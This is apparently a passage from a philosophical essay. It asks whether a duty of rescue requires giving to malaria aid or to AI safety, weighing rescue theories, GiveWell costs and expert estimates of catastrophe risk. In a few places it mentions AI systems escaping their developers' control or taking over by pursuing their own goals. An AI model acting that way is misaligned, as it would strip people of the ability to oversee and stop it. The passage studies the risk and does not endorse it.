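If the total cost of giving over a lifetime limits the duty, someone who has already given a lot to malaria nets owes less to AI safety, because donations to both causes count toward the same total. The people AI threatens have as strong a claim as before, but the donor has a stronger reason to refuse. How much less the donor owes depends on how cheaply AI safety saves lives. The table uses the invented scale above, and its costs per life come from Greaves and MacAskill's estimates and assumptions. The two middle rows count only the eight billion people now alive.

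| Use of the money | Cost per life saved, on average | Total giving after which a person may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | $4,000 | $160,000 |
| AI safety, if the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% | $12,500 | about $28,000 |
| AI safety, if the risk is 5% | $250 | $480,000 |
| AI safety, counting 100 trillion future people | $1 | about $1.1 million |

The totals cover everything a person has given to any cause. If the risk is 5 per cent, someone who has given $160,000 for nets may stop buying nets but must still give another $320,000 to AI safety. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, someone who has given $28,000 for nets may refuse to give anything to AI safety, but must keep buying nets. In the last row, AI safety saves lives 4,000 times as cheaply as nets, yet the total is only seven times as large. Over 40 years, that is about $28,000 a year, nearly everything the donor spends on luxuries.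 The totals depend on the scale chosen and on giving full weight to tiny chances of saving very large numbers of people, so anyone who gives such chances less weight will think people owe less to AI safety.

If aid and AI safety were separate duties, each with its own limit, the limits would hardly protect a donor. A person who owed up to $160,000 to each of ten causes could owe up to $1.6 million. Barry and Lawford-Smith mention a narrower exception, that it may always be wrong to refuse to help prevent a catastrophe when one can do so without significant further sacrifice. People may accept this even if they think there is a point at which they have done enough. Under this exception, a donor who has given a fortune for malaria nets could refuse to give up a career for AI safety, but could not refuse to sign a petition that might help.

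## The case that rescue duties apply only in emergencies

Singer treats saving the drowning child as one case of a general duty to prevent bad things from happening. Several philosophers think rescue is a separate duty that arises only in emergencies, and that people owe something different, and perhaps less, to those in lasting need. On their view, someone who gives nothing to a malaria charity has not done the same kind of wrong as someone who leaves the child in the pond. If they are right, whether the duty of rescue covers the danger from AI depends on whether that danger is an emergency.

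### Nearby rescue and sympathy

Richard Miller (2004), in *Beneficence, duty and distance*, replaces Singer's principle with two others. The Principle of Nearby Rescue covers people in urgent peril whom we encounter nearby. The Principle of Sympathy covers our response to need in general and is much less demanding. Miller holds that he must ruin a $400 suit to save a drowning toddler, but has no duty to give $400 to save children in a distant village from dying of dysentery (quoted in Robson 2012, *What We Owe the Global Poor*).

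Sympathy concerns a person's underlying readiness to help, not each separate chance to do so. Miller holds that people should care enough about others' needs that caring any more would carry "a significant risk of worsening one's life". A life gets worse, in this sense, when someone can no longer afford a worthwhile goal that is part of who they are. A person with the right degree of sympathy might buy expensive shirts only occasionally, in the sales, and give to Oxfam instead, but could still own a decent stereo, and the pianist from the earlier examples could keep the piano.

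Slater (2021), in *Miller's Tale*, objects that people with expensive goals would owe very little. Someone whose great ambition is to explore every capital city could spend tens of thousands of dollars on travel and give nothing away. Slater also imagines that the billionaire Leona Helmsley, who was famously mean, took pride in that reputation. Becoming kinder would then have made her life worse by her own standards, so sympathy could not have required it.

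This is a serious fault in Miller's account of aid, but it doesn't affect his account of rescue. One could accept Nearby Rescue along with a stricter duty to the poor. Robson's own complaint applies to both principles. Miller relies on what people ordinarily believe about helping, and Robson finds no argument that these beliefs, which Singer wanted to change, deserve such trust.

### A duty to do one particular thing

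Violetta Igneski argues that the duties of rescue and aid differ in what they require a person to do. Her dissertation, *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001), uses an old distinction between perfect duties, which require a particular act, and imperfect duties, which require us to adopt an aim and act on it. When a child is drowning in a pond, it is clear who must do what for whom, and a passer-by who pulls the child out has done everything the duty requires. With poverty, people must make helping the needy one of their aims. They may choose how to pursue that aim, and they can do their share but never complete it.

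Igneski does not claim that the duty to rescue is always stronger than the duty to help the poor, so someone who may choose which poor people to help could still owe them a great deal. Her distinction also handles cases that Nearby Rescue does not obviously cover. In Sinclair's example, George dials a wrong number and reaches a stranger in another state, who starts to lose consciousness during the call when his aneurysm ruptures. George has never been near the stranger, but he knows who needs help and that he should call an ambulance.

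Other followers of Kant doubt that there are two separate duties. *Kant's Moral Theory and Demandingness* (2015) argues that our freedom to choose how to help shrinks in certain circumstances. At the pond, there is only one way left to help. If this is right, the strictness of a duty can vary with the number of ways to fulfil it. An engineer who alone discovers that an AI system is about to escape the company's control has far less choice than a donor worried about AI, who can choose among many organisations.

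When many people could help, it may be unclear who must act. David Miller (2020) argues in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* that if several people on a beach could save a drowning bather, the duty belongs at first to the whole group. The group must agree on who does what before each person has a definite task. For AI, this suggests that people's first duty would be to help set up institutions that could assign the work.

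### Rescue as mutual insurance

In *The ethics of emergencies*, Sterri and Moen (2020) compare rescue with insurance to explain why most people think they must ruin $3,000 worth of belongings to save a child drowning in a pond, but need not give $3,000 to a malaria charity.

Insurance works well for large, rare losses. If thieves take one car in a hundred each year and a car costs $10,000, a hundred owners can pay $100 each to replace the stolen one. Insuring against a dirty car would be pointless, because every owner regularly needs a car wash. Owners would also take less care to keep their cars clean if others shared the bill, a problem insurers call moral hazard.

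Some dangers arise too suddenly for people to arrange help by written contract. A diner who chokes needs help from whoever is in the restaurant. Sterri and Moen argue that people therefore take part in an informal insurance scheme, in which the premium is a willingness to help others. To limit how much people must do for others, the scheme covers mainly serious, rare and unexpected dangers, and only the help a person needs to get out of them. If a chief executive breaks a leg in a car crash, a passing driver must take him to hospital, but need not take him to a board meeting instead, even if the meeting matters more.

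On this account, someone who leaves a child to drown is a free rider, who benefits from the scheme's protection without contributing to it. Allowing excuses would weaken the scheme, so the passer-by must go in even if he could have saved more children elsewhere by selling the suit he ruins. People also can't refuse a rescue because they have already given a lot to charity, as they eventually could if the duty were limited by how much a person had sacrificed over a lifetime.

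The priority of emergencies has limits, however. Sterri and Moen think it would arguably be right to let one child drown if that would save a thousand distant people over the next year. They add that others might still be wise to blame the person who did it, to protect the scheme.

They also accept that people may have a duty to give a substantial part of their income to effective charities. But they argue that the pond case cannot establish this duty, because the passer-by has an additional reason to help that the donor lacks.

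### No duty without an agreement

Ryan Davis (2023), in *The Strength and Scope of Duty*, holds that nobody has to help anyone unless they have voluntarily taken on the responsibility, a view Davis calls "rights minimalism". It prohibits interfering with other people, but it implies that even the passer-by at the pond has no duty to wade in. Other people's needs can justify giving up a home or a pension to help them but never require it, so Davis regards effective altruists as moral heroes.

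Part of the argument is that no principled stopping point exists between owing nothing and owing nearly everything. Davis retells the true story of Julia, who had given all her money to Oxfam and asked her partner to buy her a candied apple for about $4. She later cried because the money might have helped to buy a bed net that saved a child. Davis says her reaction makes sense if we owe the poor as much as Singer thinks. Most people find it excessive, but Davis thinks our intuitions about how much we owe are almost worthless as evidence.

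Davis also borrows a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which only the touch of the actor Henry Fonda's hand can save a dying woman. She has no right to make him fly across the country to her. Thomson thought it would be strange if she acquired a right to his touch just because he was already in the room. Refusing would be indecent but would not violate her rights, and Davis infers that it would break no moral requirement.

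Davis favours the view that an act is morally wrong only if other people could, in principle, step in to prevent it. But this test seems to count against minimalism. David Miller imagines a non-swimmer on a beach with a strong swimmer who calmly watches someone drown. The non-swimmer may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea unless he goes in. If that is right, others may enforce the duty of rescue. Davis could reply that we should not trust this intuition either, but then we must also give up our confidence about the pond case, which is hard to do.

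### How the views sort the dangers

The table applies each view to four dangers and shows who, if anyone, would have a duty of *rescue*. Richard Miller, Igneski, and Sterri and Moen all allow that there may be other duties to help.

| | Richard Miller | Igneski | Sterri and Moen | Ryan Davis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the duty** | Urgent peril close at hand | A definite act for a definite person | A serious, rare and unexpected danger that bystanders can relieve | A voluntary agreement to help |
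| **Chronic poverty** | Nobody, unless they meet someone in urgent peril | Nobody, in general | Nobody: the need is constant and predictable | People who have promised to give |
| **Famine** | People on the spot | Someone with food who meets a starving person | People on the spot, until organised relief arrives | Relief workers |
| **Pandemic** | Someone whose neighbour collapses | A doctor with a patient | Bystanders at the outbreak, until health services can cope | Doctors and health officials |
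| **AI catastrophe** | Nobody, until the danger is urgent and close | A few insiders with a clear task | Unclear: serious and rare, but widely predicted | Staff who have agreed to prevent it |

The insurance model gives the least support to aid for chronic poverty, although philosophers have used the pond example mainly to argue for such aid. The refugee crisis Singer wrote about in 1971 was closer to an emergency, since a cyclone and a war had helped cause it. Malaria, by contrast, returns every year. Someone who thinks special duties arise only in emergencies might therefore feel more obliged to help prevent an AI catastrophe than to buy bed nets.

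The insurance model offers another reason for this. Sterri and Moen expect informal schemes to cover dangers that threaten everyone about equally. Malaria hardly threatens a donor in London, who would gain little from a scheme that covered it, but an AI catastrophe could kill that donor too.

But insurance also depends on most members being safe while a few are in trouble. A hundred car owners can together replace one stolen car, but not if all their cars are stolen on the same night. If AI threatened everyone at once, there would be no safe bystanders to rescue the others. People would have to help each other through prevention, which is usually a job for institutions.

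Under Davis's minimalism, a person's duty to help depends on what they have agreed to do. Someone who has signed Giving What We Can's pledge may owe a tenth of their income, while a richer neighbour who never signed owes nothing. A safety researcher hired to report dangerous behaviour in an AI system has a duty to report it. Minimalism also prohibits harming people, so a company that builds a dangerous system could have more demanding duties than people who merely decline to help.

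### If emergencies happen every day

The strongest objection to this view is that a child dying of malaria faces an emergency, however many other children are dying of it. The fever may come on suddenly, and without treatment the child could die within days. If a child fell into Singer's pond every morning, today's child would need help just as badly as the first. Ashford (2018) describes duties of aid as "of the utmost moral urgency" in *Severe poverty as an unjust emergency*.

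Sterri and Moen can agree that dying of malaria is as bad as drowning, but they think whether something is an emergency also depends on whether it makes sense for bystanders to drop everything and deal with it. People who had to do this whenever they learned of someone in extreme poverty could hardly function as parents, friends or workers, and this could do serious damage in the long run. If children fell into a town's pond every morning, the town would put up a fence and hire a lifeguard rather than rely on passersby.

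This is a good argument for fences and lifeguards, but it leaves open what people should do when there are none. If the town refuses to pay for them, passers-by must still pull children out of the water, at least until helping takes over their lives. Many poor countries lack the institutions that would protect children from malaria, and donors can help provide them. Bed nets are more like the fence than a rescue, since a child who gets one may not be ill yet. It would be odd if we owed a great deal to a child with a fever but almost nothing towards preventing the fever, when prevention may save more children for the same money.

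The insurance model also struggles to explain why we must save toddlers, who have never contributed to the scheme, and disabled people who may never be able to rescue anyone. Sterri and Moen could answer that people would agree to the scheme if they did not know their position in society. But people who did not know where they would be born would also want protection against being born into extreme poverty. They might prefer to get it from institutions, but they would still want someone to pay for it.

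In *Collectivizing Rescue Obligations in Bioethics*, Garrett criticises the habit of picturing rescues as random, unanticipated events between individuals. He argues that much of the appeal of rescue cases comes from leaving out their context. The objection applies to both sides of this debate. Singer uses a one-off accident to support a duty to relieve a permanent problem, while defenders of the emergency view treat the problem's permanence as a reason to ask less of bystanders. The emergency view is most convincing as an account of why we blame the person at the pond so much more than the non-donor, but it gives much weaker grounds for thinking that the non-donor owes little.

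### When a prediction becomes an emergency

An emergency can be foreseen. Suppose engineers tell a council that a dam will fail in ten years unless it is repaired. At that point, the council has a maintenance problem. If it does nothing and the dam is about to burst, the people living below face an emergency, even though everyone had ten years' notice. Similarly, people have warned about an AI catastrophe for years, so it would not be unexpected in the way that a child's fall into a pond is, but it could still become an emergency.

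Sterri and Moen exclude predictable needs largely because institutions can meet them better and because people may take less care if they can count on being rescued. The first reason no longer applies once the institutions have failed and there is no time to fix them. This suggests that a predicted danger becomes an emergency when people can no longer rely on ordinary institutions to deal with it in time. The deadline for acting may come long before the harm. If an asteroid were due to hit Earth in thirty years, but only a rocket launched this year could deflect it, it would already be an emergency.

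Nobody knows when the last chance to prevent an AI catastrophe will come. People who trust governments and companies to handle the danger can treat it as a matter for ordinary regulation, while those who expect these institutions to fail within a few years have good reason to call it an emergency already. But institutions also fail children with malaria every year, so by the same reasoning malaria would be an emergency too, unless an emergency must also be short-lived.

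Even in an emergency, people have a duty of rescue only if they can do something useful. When a dam is about to burst, the engineer must open the sluice gates and a villager with a phone must warn the neighbours, but a stranger two hundred miles away may have no way to help. With AI, the people best placed to act are those who build, test or regulate the systems. Other people would have a duty of rescue only if there were some definite way for them to help.

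Some duties may begin before an emergency does. In *The Duty to Take Rescue Precautions*, Rulli and Wendler argue that people who could reasonably avoid needing rescue can have a duty to take precautions, and they apply this to some uninsured people in the United States. Since an AI catastrophe could put almost everyone in need of rescue, a similar duty might require ordinary people to support sensible safeguards, even if none of them could rescue anyone later.

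David Miller thinks that people have no prior duty to put themselves where they are likely to have to rescue someone. A person who deliberately avoids such places is "something of a moral louse", but does not wrong the people they might have saved. By that standard, Gowers wronged nobody when he avoided the subject of AI risk for fear of the responsibilities it might bring. But if people have a duty to take precautions against a shared danger, they may also have a duty to find out whether the danger is real.

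## What a donation achieves in aid and in AI safety

A donation counts as an easy rescue only if it costs the donor little and has a good chance of saving someone. Researchers have measured much of what an aid donor needs to know. In AI safety, they can count the money but have to rely on judgement to estimate the size of the danger and how donations affect it.

### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell recommends four charities that mainly save young children. The table gives their average costs for 2022 to 2024 and the evidence ratings from GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*.

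| Programme | Cost of the item | Cost per life saved | GiveWell's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 | Very strong, though results vary by study |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $7 per child | $4,000 | Exceptionally strong |
| Cash for families who vaccinate infants | $146 per infant | $4,500 | Exceptionally strong |
| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 | Exceptionally strong |

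Saving a life costs about 900 times as much as buying a net because most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) includes an estimate, later updated, that shows how this cost is calculated for malaria medicine in Nigeria. One monthly round of medicine costs $1.37 per child and the average child gets 4.4 rounds, so $3,000 pays for about 500 children. Around 70 per cent of malaria deaths happen in the months when children receive the medicine, and the medicine prevents an estimated 46 per cent of those deaths. If three of the 500 children would otherwise die of malaria that year, about two of the deaths would fall in those months, and the medicine would prevent one.

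GiveWell takes the price of the medicine from the charity's records and the medicine's effect from trials. It uses an estimate of the death rate in the area. It also has to judge how much of the money another funder, such as a government, would have supplied anyway.

The cost of saving a life varies by place. In March 2024 GiveWell funded the same malaria medicine at about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. An additional donation may also save fewer lives per dollar than the average. GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) imagines a charity that can save 200 lives by spending its first $1 million in the areas with the most malaria, and 250 more with the next $2 million. The average cost is about $6,700 per life saved, but the cost after the first million is $8,000.

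GiveWell's totals provide a rough check on the cost per life saved. It directed $1.45 billion to these charities from 2009 to 2024 and expects the money to save about 340,000 lives, at nearly $4,300 each. In his October 2026 post, Singer puts the total at $1.4 billion, or about $4,100 per life, which is the figure used in the comparison below. But the check is not independent of GiveWell's other estimates, because GiveWell never calculated the effect of grants from before 2020 and assumed that those dollars did as much good as dollars given in 2021.

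Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that the foundation had committed more than $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations and believed this had saved over 100,000 lives, or about one per $10,000. That figure overstates the cost of saving a life, since some of the programmes also raise incomes or improve health. Even at $10,000 per life, many people in rich countries could afford to save one by giving over several years.

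### After the aid cuts

In 2025 the US government shut down USAID, its foreign aid agency. Singer cites research suggesting that the American cuts will have caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. If so, a few political decisions may have caused about as many deaths as GiveWell expects to prevent with sixteen years of donations.

The cuts' effect on the cost of saving a life is less clear. GiveWell's published costs come from grants it approved before February 2025, so they predate most of the cuts. A donation achieves more when a government stops paying for a good programme, because a private donor can take the programme over and the donor's money is less likely to replace money that would have come anyway. But charities often depend on public clinics and health workers, and donated nets and vaccines achieve less if nobody is left to deliver them.

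GiveWell responded in part by paying for health supplies and advising governments. According to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), 71 per cent of the money it directed in 2025, or $303 million, went to programmes outside its four top charities. The costs in the table therefore apply to only a minority of what it now funds.

GiveWell increased its grants by more than 20 per cent in 2025 without having to settle for marginal projects, which suggests that good opportunities remain. It generally considered programmes that did at least eight times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, and its grants averaged sixteen times. The weakest programmes it would fund therefore probably do about half as much good per dollar as the average one, so a cautious donor might expect to pay nearer $8,000 than $4,000 to save the next life.

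### How likely an AI catastrophe is, and how soon

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that nobody has a scientific way to work out the odds that AI will kill everyone. People who offer odds also often mean different things by "doom". In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave much higher figures.

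Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, when asked a similar question before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent. People who are already worried are more likely to attend such an event. They are also more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so the opinions of people in that field should be discounted for the same reason.

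A broader panel of experts gave lower estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). They estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. For slow AI progress, the median estimate was 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. For rapid progress, it was 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100.

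Other estimates concern much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of proving catastrophic by 2030, meaning that they would cause at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A donor therefore can't use these figures as the chance that eight billion people will die.

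Some people who have worked at the leading AI companies are far more pessimistic. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that estimate from a senior researcher at the company. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

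Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the most prominent recent warning. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes him as calling it "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people, though not necessarily everyone, would die.

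A week later Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year unless the industry slows down (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to develop much more slowly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they gave an 80 per cent chance that AI would match top professionals at nearly all desk work by 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. That date now looks too late. The same experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. One model had already reached 3.1 hours in early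 May, before the survey closed. Christiano also points to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month.

Fast progress makes an early catastrophe more plausible, but it does not show that AI will take over or that a takeover would be fatal. We also can't tell from past forecasts whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists did no better than superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Reasonable people can put the danger at 1 per cent or at 20 per cent.

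### What the money does

Spending on AI safety is growing fast. The entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million in grants for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both totals are rough, because some money is counted twice when one funder gives it to another, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 also covers catastrophic risks other than AI.

It is much harder to estimate how much the money lowers the risk, because nobody can run the kind of trial that researchers ran for malaria medicine. Researchers can test whether a technique makes a particular model behave better, but they must still guess whether companies will adopt it, whether it will work on more powerful systems and whether it will prevent an accident.

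Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $1 billion would remove at least 1 per cent of the risk was a guess of this kind. Some newer evidence concerns whether precautions would help. In the study of 272 experts, the number of risks given more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five when the experts assumed that governments and companies took practical precautions. Christiano puts the risk over the next year at "significantly more than" 10 per cent if developers race ahead without precautions.

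Many informed people therefore believe that much of the danger is avoidable. That belief supports AI safety work in general, but a donor cannot work out from it what a dollar achieves. The experts did not say what their precautions would cost, or whether donations could lead anyone to take them.

### Where the two causes break even

If $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the chance that all eight billion people die by 0.1 percentage points, it saves eight million lives in expectation, at $125 each. A gift of $4,100 saves one life on average through aid, and at that rate would save about 33 in expectation through AI safety.

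The odds of success are very different, however. Aid spreads the $4,100 over hundreds of children, with a small chance of saving each one. If those chances are independent, the gift has about a 63 per cent chance of saving at least one child. If GiveWell has overestimated the benefits by a factor of two, the chance is still 39 per cent. The same gift to AI safety has about a one in 240 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. People who doubt that such a small chance can create a duty will not be persuaded by the 33 lives.

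At $4,100 per life, $1 billion of aid saves about 244,000 people. For those who do count expected lives, $1 billion spent on AI safety does as much good if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by only about 0.003 percentage points, or one in 33,000.

The larger the danger, the smaller the share of it that $1 billion spent on AI safety must remove to match aid. The table shows that share, first for a catastrophe that kills everyone and then for one that kills a tenth of humanity.

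| Chance of the catastrophe | Share $1 billion must remove if everyone would die | Share it must remove if a tenth would die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 30% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 5% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.006% | 0.06% |

If $1 billion removes 1 per cent of the danger, as Greaves and MacAskill guessed, AI safety does better than aid in seven of the ten cases. But when they made that guess, $1 billion equalled decades of AI safety funding, and it now equals about half a year's. If the next $1 billion removes only 0.1 per cent of the danger, AI safety does better in four cases. For it to do better, the chance that everyone dies must then be at least about 3 per cent, or the chance that a tenth of people die must be at least about 30 per cent.

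Other inputs matter less. If the next life saved through aid costs $8,000, the break-even point falls from 0.003 to about 0.0016 percentage points. If we count years of life instead of lives, the break-even point rises by perhaps half, because a small child saved from malaria may live another sixty years, while the average person alive today has about forty left.

The date of the catastrophe could matter more. Most people now alive will have died of other causes by 2100, so a disaster that year would kill few of the people counted here. Removing a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe this century is therefore worth much less than removing a 10 per cent risk this decade, unless people not yet born count too.

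Aid therefore meets both conditions of an easy rescue for anyone who can spare a few thousand dollars. A gift to AI safety need not cost more. It will almost certainly save nobody, but it saves more lives in expectation than aid if the risk of an AI catastrophe within a few decades is several per cent and $1 billion removes even a thousandth of that risk. I would not be surprised if both of these modest assumptions were true, but no measurement supports the second.

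### What could overturn the result

The comparison assumes that AI safety work lowers the risk, but some of it could hasten the danger by making AI more capable, as Jacob Davis argues. Funders take this worry seriously. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn set up to reduce such risks, consulted a panel of outside organisations on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute.

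The comparison depends heavily on how likely the money is to lower the risk rather than raise it. Suppose $1 billion has a 55 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 45 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected effect is a reduction of 0.01 points, which still saves three times as many lives as aid. At 51 and 49 per cent, the expected reduction is 0.002 points, and aid saves more lives. Aid can do harm too, but trials give donors good reason to think that bed nets and vaccines save more children than they hurt.

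Another worry is that AI safety lacks skilled people or political support more than it lacks money. The evidence is mixed. When a new scheme called grantmaking.ai offered $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33 projects. Money can also help with a shortage of people. The training organisation BlueDot Impact offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. It is harder to use money to recruit experienced researchers or persuade governments to act.

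If a large donor such as Coefficient Giving would have paid for a project anyway, a private gift to that project frees Coefficient's money for the next one on its list. The value of the gift then depends on how good that next project is. Suppose this year's $1.85 billion in spending lowers the risk by one percentage point, but the next dollar does only a tenth as much good as the average one. Another $1 billion would then lower the risk by about 0.05 percentage points, roughly eighteen times the break-even figure. If the whole year's spending lowers the risk by only 0.05 points, the next $1 billion falls just short of break-even on the same assumption.

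The billions that Anthropic's founders and staff have promised could further reduce what an additional dollar achieves, but most of that money has yet to arrive. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. If Christiano is right about the next three years, a gift made now may do more than a larger one made in 2028.

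New money could also make aid less cost-effective, since GiveWell funds the cheapest ways to save lives first. Some of that money will come from AI, because Coefficient now gives the Against Malaria Foundation, by default, any shares it acquires when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. But malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year, so donors are unlikely to run out of children to protect soon.

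The philosopher David Thorstad argues that effective altruists exaggerate existential risks and that the case for AI rapidly improving itself is weak. Recent progress in AI has made the second claim harder to defend. He also objects that people attach precise numbers to dangers they cannot measure, and this objection applies fully to estimates of what a donation to AI safety achieves. Someone who agrees with it need not assume the donation has no effect, but has a good reason to prefer a charity whose results researchers can check.

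### Changing career or taking political action

Someone who takes a job in AI safety usually takes it in place of another applicant, so what they achieve depends on how much better they are than that applicant. Suppose a software engineer could either donate $20,000 a year or take such a job. If the employer would rather have the engineer than the next-best applicant and an extra $100,000 a year, taking the job is worth about five times as much as the donation. If the next-best applicant is nearly as good, the engineer would do more by keeping their current job and donating.

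A few people can achieve far more by working on a problem directly than by donating. Coefficient is giving $10 million to the institute that Tsimerman founded when he left mathematics, which is more than he could plausibly have donated from a professor's salary. Most people cannot attract money on that scale. In aid, charities can often hire local staff for much less than a professional from a rich country earns, so that professional will usually save more lives by donating than by going to do the work.

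Political action may matter more than either. Gowers reports that even Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematics, especially in the short term. At $4,100 per life saved, a treaty that lowered the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point would save as many lives in expectation as $328 billion in aid.

Writing a letter in support of a treaty takes little effort, though one person's influence is tiny. If the treaty would save 80 million lives in expectation, a letter that raises the chance of a treaty by one in 16 billion does as much good as a $20 gift to aid. That is a very small increase, although a campaign can also backfire, for instance by provoking governments to race in secret. Writing the letter also leaves the donor's money free for malaria nets. The same reasoning applies to a letter about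 foreign aid, where the American cuts show how much good or harm governments can do.

People inside the AI companies have more influence than anyone writing from outside. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. An engineer at either company may do more good by arguing for that pause than by making any donation.

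## Whether people not yet born can be rescued

When Greaves and colleagues estimate that a £10,000 gift to AI safety does as much good as saving 10,000 people, nearly all of those people belong to the distant future. The child in the pond is alive now and will drown unless someone acts. Whether a gift to AI safety can be a rescue therefore depends partly on who the victims of a catastrophe would be. There are three groups:

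- the living, whom the catastrophe would kill
- people not yet born who will exist whatever we do, and whose lives it could shorten or make worse
- people who would have lived if humanity had survived, but who will never exist if it dies out.

A person can need rescuing before they are born, although only living people clearly resemble the drowning child. Suppose a hotel guest notices a fault that will make a lift fall in about ten years, killing a six-year-old girl, unless someone phones to get it repaired. Her parents have not met yet, but that is a poor excuse for not calling, since she would lose as much as the drowning child would.

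People who never exist are harder to think of as victims. A girl will die too soon if the guest does not call, but if humanity dies out, there will be nobody in later centuries who has lost anything.

### Who would have been born anyway?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, Jan Narveson said that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". This is the idea behind person-affecting views, such as the one Singer defended in the 1970s. On such views, a couple who decide not to have a child let nobody down, even if the child would have had a good life. By the same reasoning, extinction is bad because it kills the living, and the absence of later generations makes it no worse.

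The non-identity problem arises because our choices also affect who is born. In an example of Derek Parfit's, a community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. As a result, people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But conservation would have changed when people had children, and a child conceived at a different time would be a different child. After two centuries, hardly anyone alive would have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If these people's lives are still worth living, the community has not made them worse off, yet most people think it did wrong.

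A treaty to slow down AI would also change who is born, because it would affect people's jobs, incomes and travel. Apart from babies already on the way, there are very few particular people who will be born regardless of what we do. The hotel guest's duty is clear only if we assume that the phone call will not affect whether the girl is born.

The timing of an AI catastrophe matters for the same reason. If AI killed everyone in 2100, most of the dead would be people born after today. But acting now to prevent the catastrophe would change who is born, so most of those people would never exist. On a strict person-affecting view, our action would rescue very few of them. This puzzle hardly arises if the catastrophe comes within a few years, since almost everyone it would kill is already alive.

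### Do high stakes create a duty?

Mogensen, who does not hold a person-affecting view, grants that effects on the far future may largely determine which of our options is best, but doubts that we must therefore choose it. His "Staking Our Future" (2019) responds to an early draft by Greaves and MacAskill. The draft relied on what he calls the Stakes Principle: when the stakes are high, rights and personal permissions tend to become insignificant, so people ought to do what is best.

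The principle is trivially true if "high" means high enough to override everything else, but then we cannot use it to work out which stakes are high enough. If "high" means only that a lot of value is at stake, Mogensen thinks a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon refutes the principle. Jones lies trapped under equipment at a television station, getting painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think we should free him however many viewers there are.

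A defender of the principle could say that freeing Jones is also the best outcome. Mogensen replies that it would be better to spare a large number of people slightly milder pain than to spare Jones, and better still to spare an even larger number something even milder. After enough steps, sparing a vast audience the annoyance of missing the match is better than sparing Jones. So the best outcome is to leave Jones where he is, yet we ought to free him, or at least we may.

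Mogensen argues that the same chain does not show that we *ought* to leave him there, because "ought" does not carry over from one comparison to the next as "better" does. His example, based on one by Frances Kamm, is a runaway train heading for five people. We ought to divert it towards one person, killing him, rather than let the five die. We ought to let the five die rather than push the one person in front of the train, which would stop it but leave him with terrible injuries. But it does not follow that we ought to divert the train and kill him rather than push him, since he would survive the push with a life just worth living.

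Jones's case shows that trivial benefits need not create a duty, even when they add up to a large total. Extinction is different because people would lose their whole lives. Mogensen also rejects the idea that a small chance of saving each person's life is a trivial benefit. That idea would imply that we should treat one dying patient rather than vaccinate a whole population, even if the vaccine would save millions. His main argument is instead about who would benefit.

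### Better, but not required

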